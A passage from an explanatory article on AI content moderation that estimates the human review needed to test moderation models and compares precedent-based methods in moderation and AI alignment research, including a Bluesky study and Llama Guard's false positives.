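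Rule changes also still require people. The policy team can add a new rule to a model's instructions in minutes, but people have to judge a fresh set of posts under that rule to check whether the model applies it correctly. This relabelling is now for testing rather than training, so it may require hundreds of posts instead of hundreds of thousands.

Keeping enough human judgment for this would be cheap. A platform could randomly sample 1,000 of its models' decisions a month in each of 100 languages and have three people judge each one without seeing the model's answer. At a minute per judgment, this would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 31 full-time reviewers. At five minutes, it would take about 156. Either number is a small fraction of the 15,000 reviewers Meta once reported. Finding people who know each language and its speakers' politics would be harder, especially after the contractors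 who employed them have closed their offices.

### Precedents and the comparison with AI alignment

Majumdar and colleagues base their two ways of instructing a model on civil law, which relies on written codes, and common law, which gives more weight to earlier rulings. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, have borrowed the same idea, and some explicitly connect it with moderation.

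*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) treats moderating posts and building AI that reflects a group's values as versions of one problem. In both, a group writes guidelines, people interpret them inconsistently, and the guidelines don't cover unusual cases. Chen and Zhang gave human and machine decision-makers past cases along with the group's verdicts, and both matched the group's judgments more closely than they did with guidelines alone. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting such precedents for chatbots. Experts would identify the features that matter in a field, a language model would generate variations on real questions, and members of the public would judge them.

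Precedents are appealing because they can record judgments that nobody has managed to write as rules. If the platform accepted the Oversight Board's ruling on the German post, that ruling would give a model more guidance on unqualified attacks on migrants than another paragraph of rules about quantifiers.

The Bluesky study is less encouraging. Gemini did about as well with examples as with written rules (0.59 against 0.60), at 2.7 times the cost, and most of the downloadable models did worse. Giving models the past cases most similar to the post, which is roughly what a lawyer would look for, worked badly because the models flagged too much. But this was a hard test for precedents. The models saw about 90 posts that Bluesky had labelled and only ten safe ones, so nearly all the closest precedents pointed towards a violation. The researchers thought about one in six of Bluesky's labelled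 posts was harmless. A fairer test would include posts that narrowly stayed up, because a lawyer also needs similar cases that went the other way.

Some evidence also suggests that methods don't always transfer well between the two fields. Llama Guard, applying its own list of harms, flagged 15% of a set of ordinary posts from news organisations, universities and similar bodies, although the researchers considered none of the posts harmful. Its training on chatbot conversations apparently made it worse at judging what people say to each other in public.

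Alipour and colleagues argue that disputes between moderators are part of how a community works out its norms, and not only errors to correct. A system that learns from final verdicts has no record of the objections, so it can't tell a rule everyone accepts from one that passed by a single vote. A collection of precedents could include the objections, as the Oversight Board does when it publishes its minority's views, but only if the people building it choose to store them.
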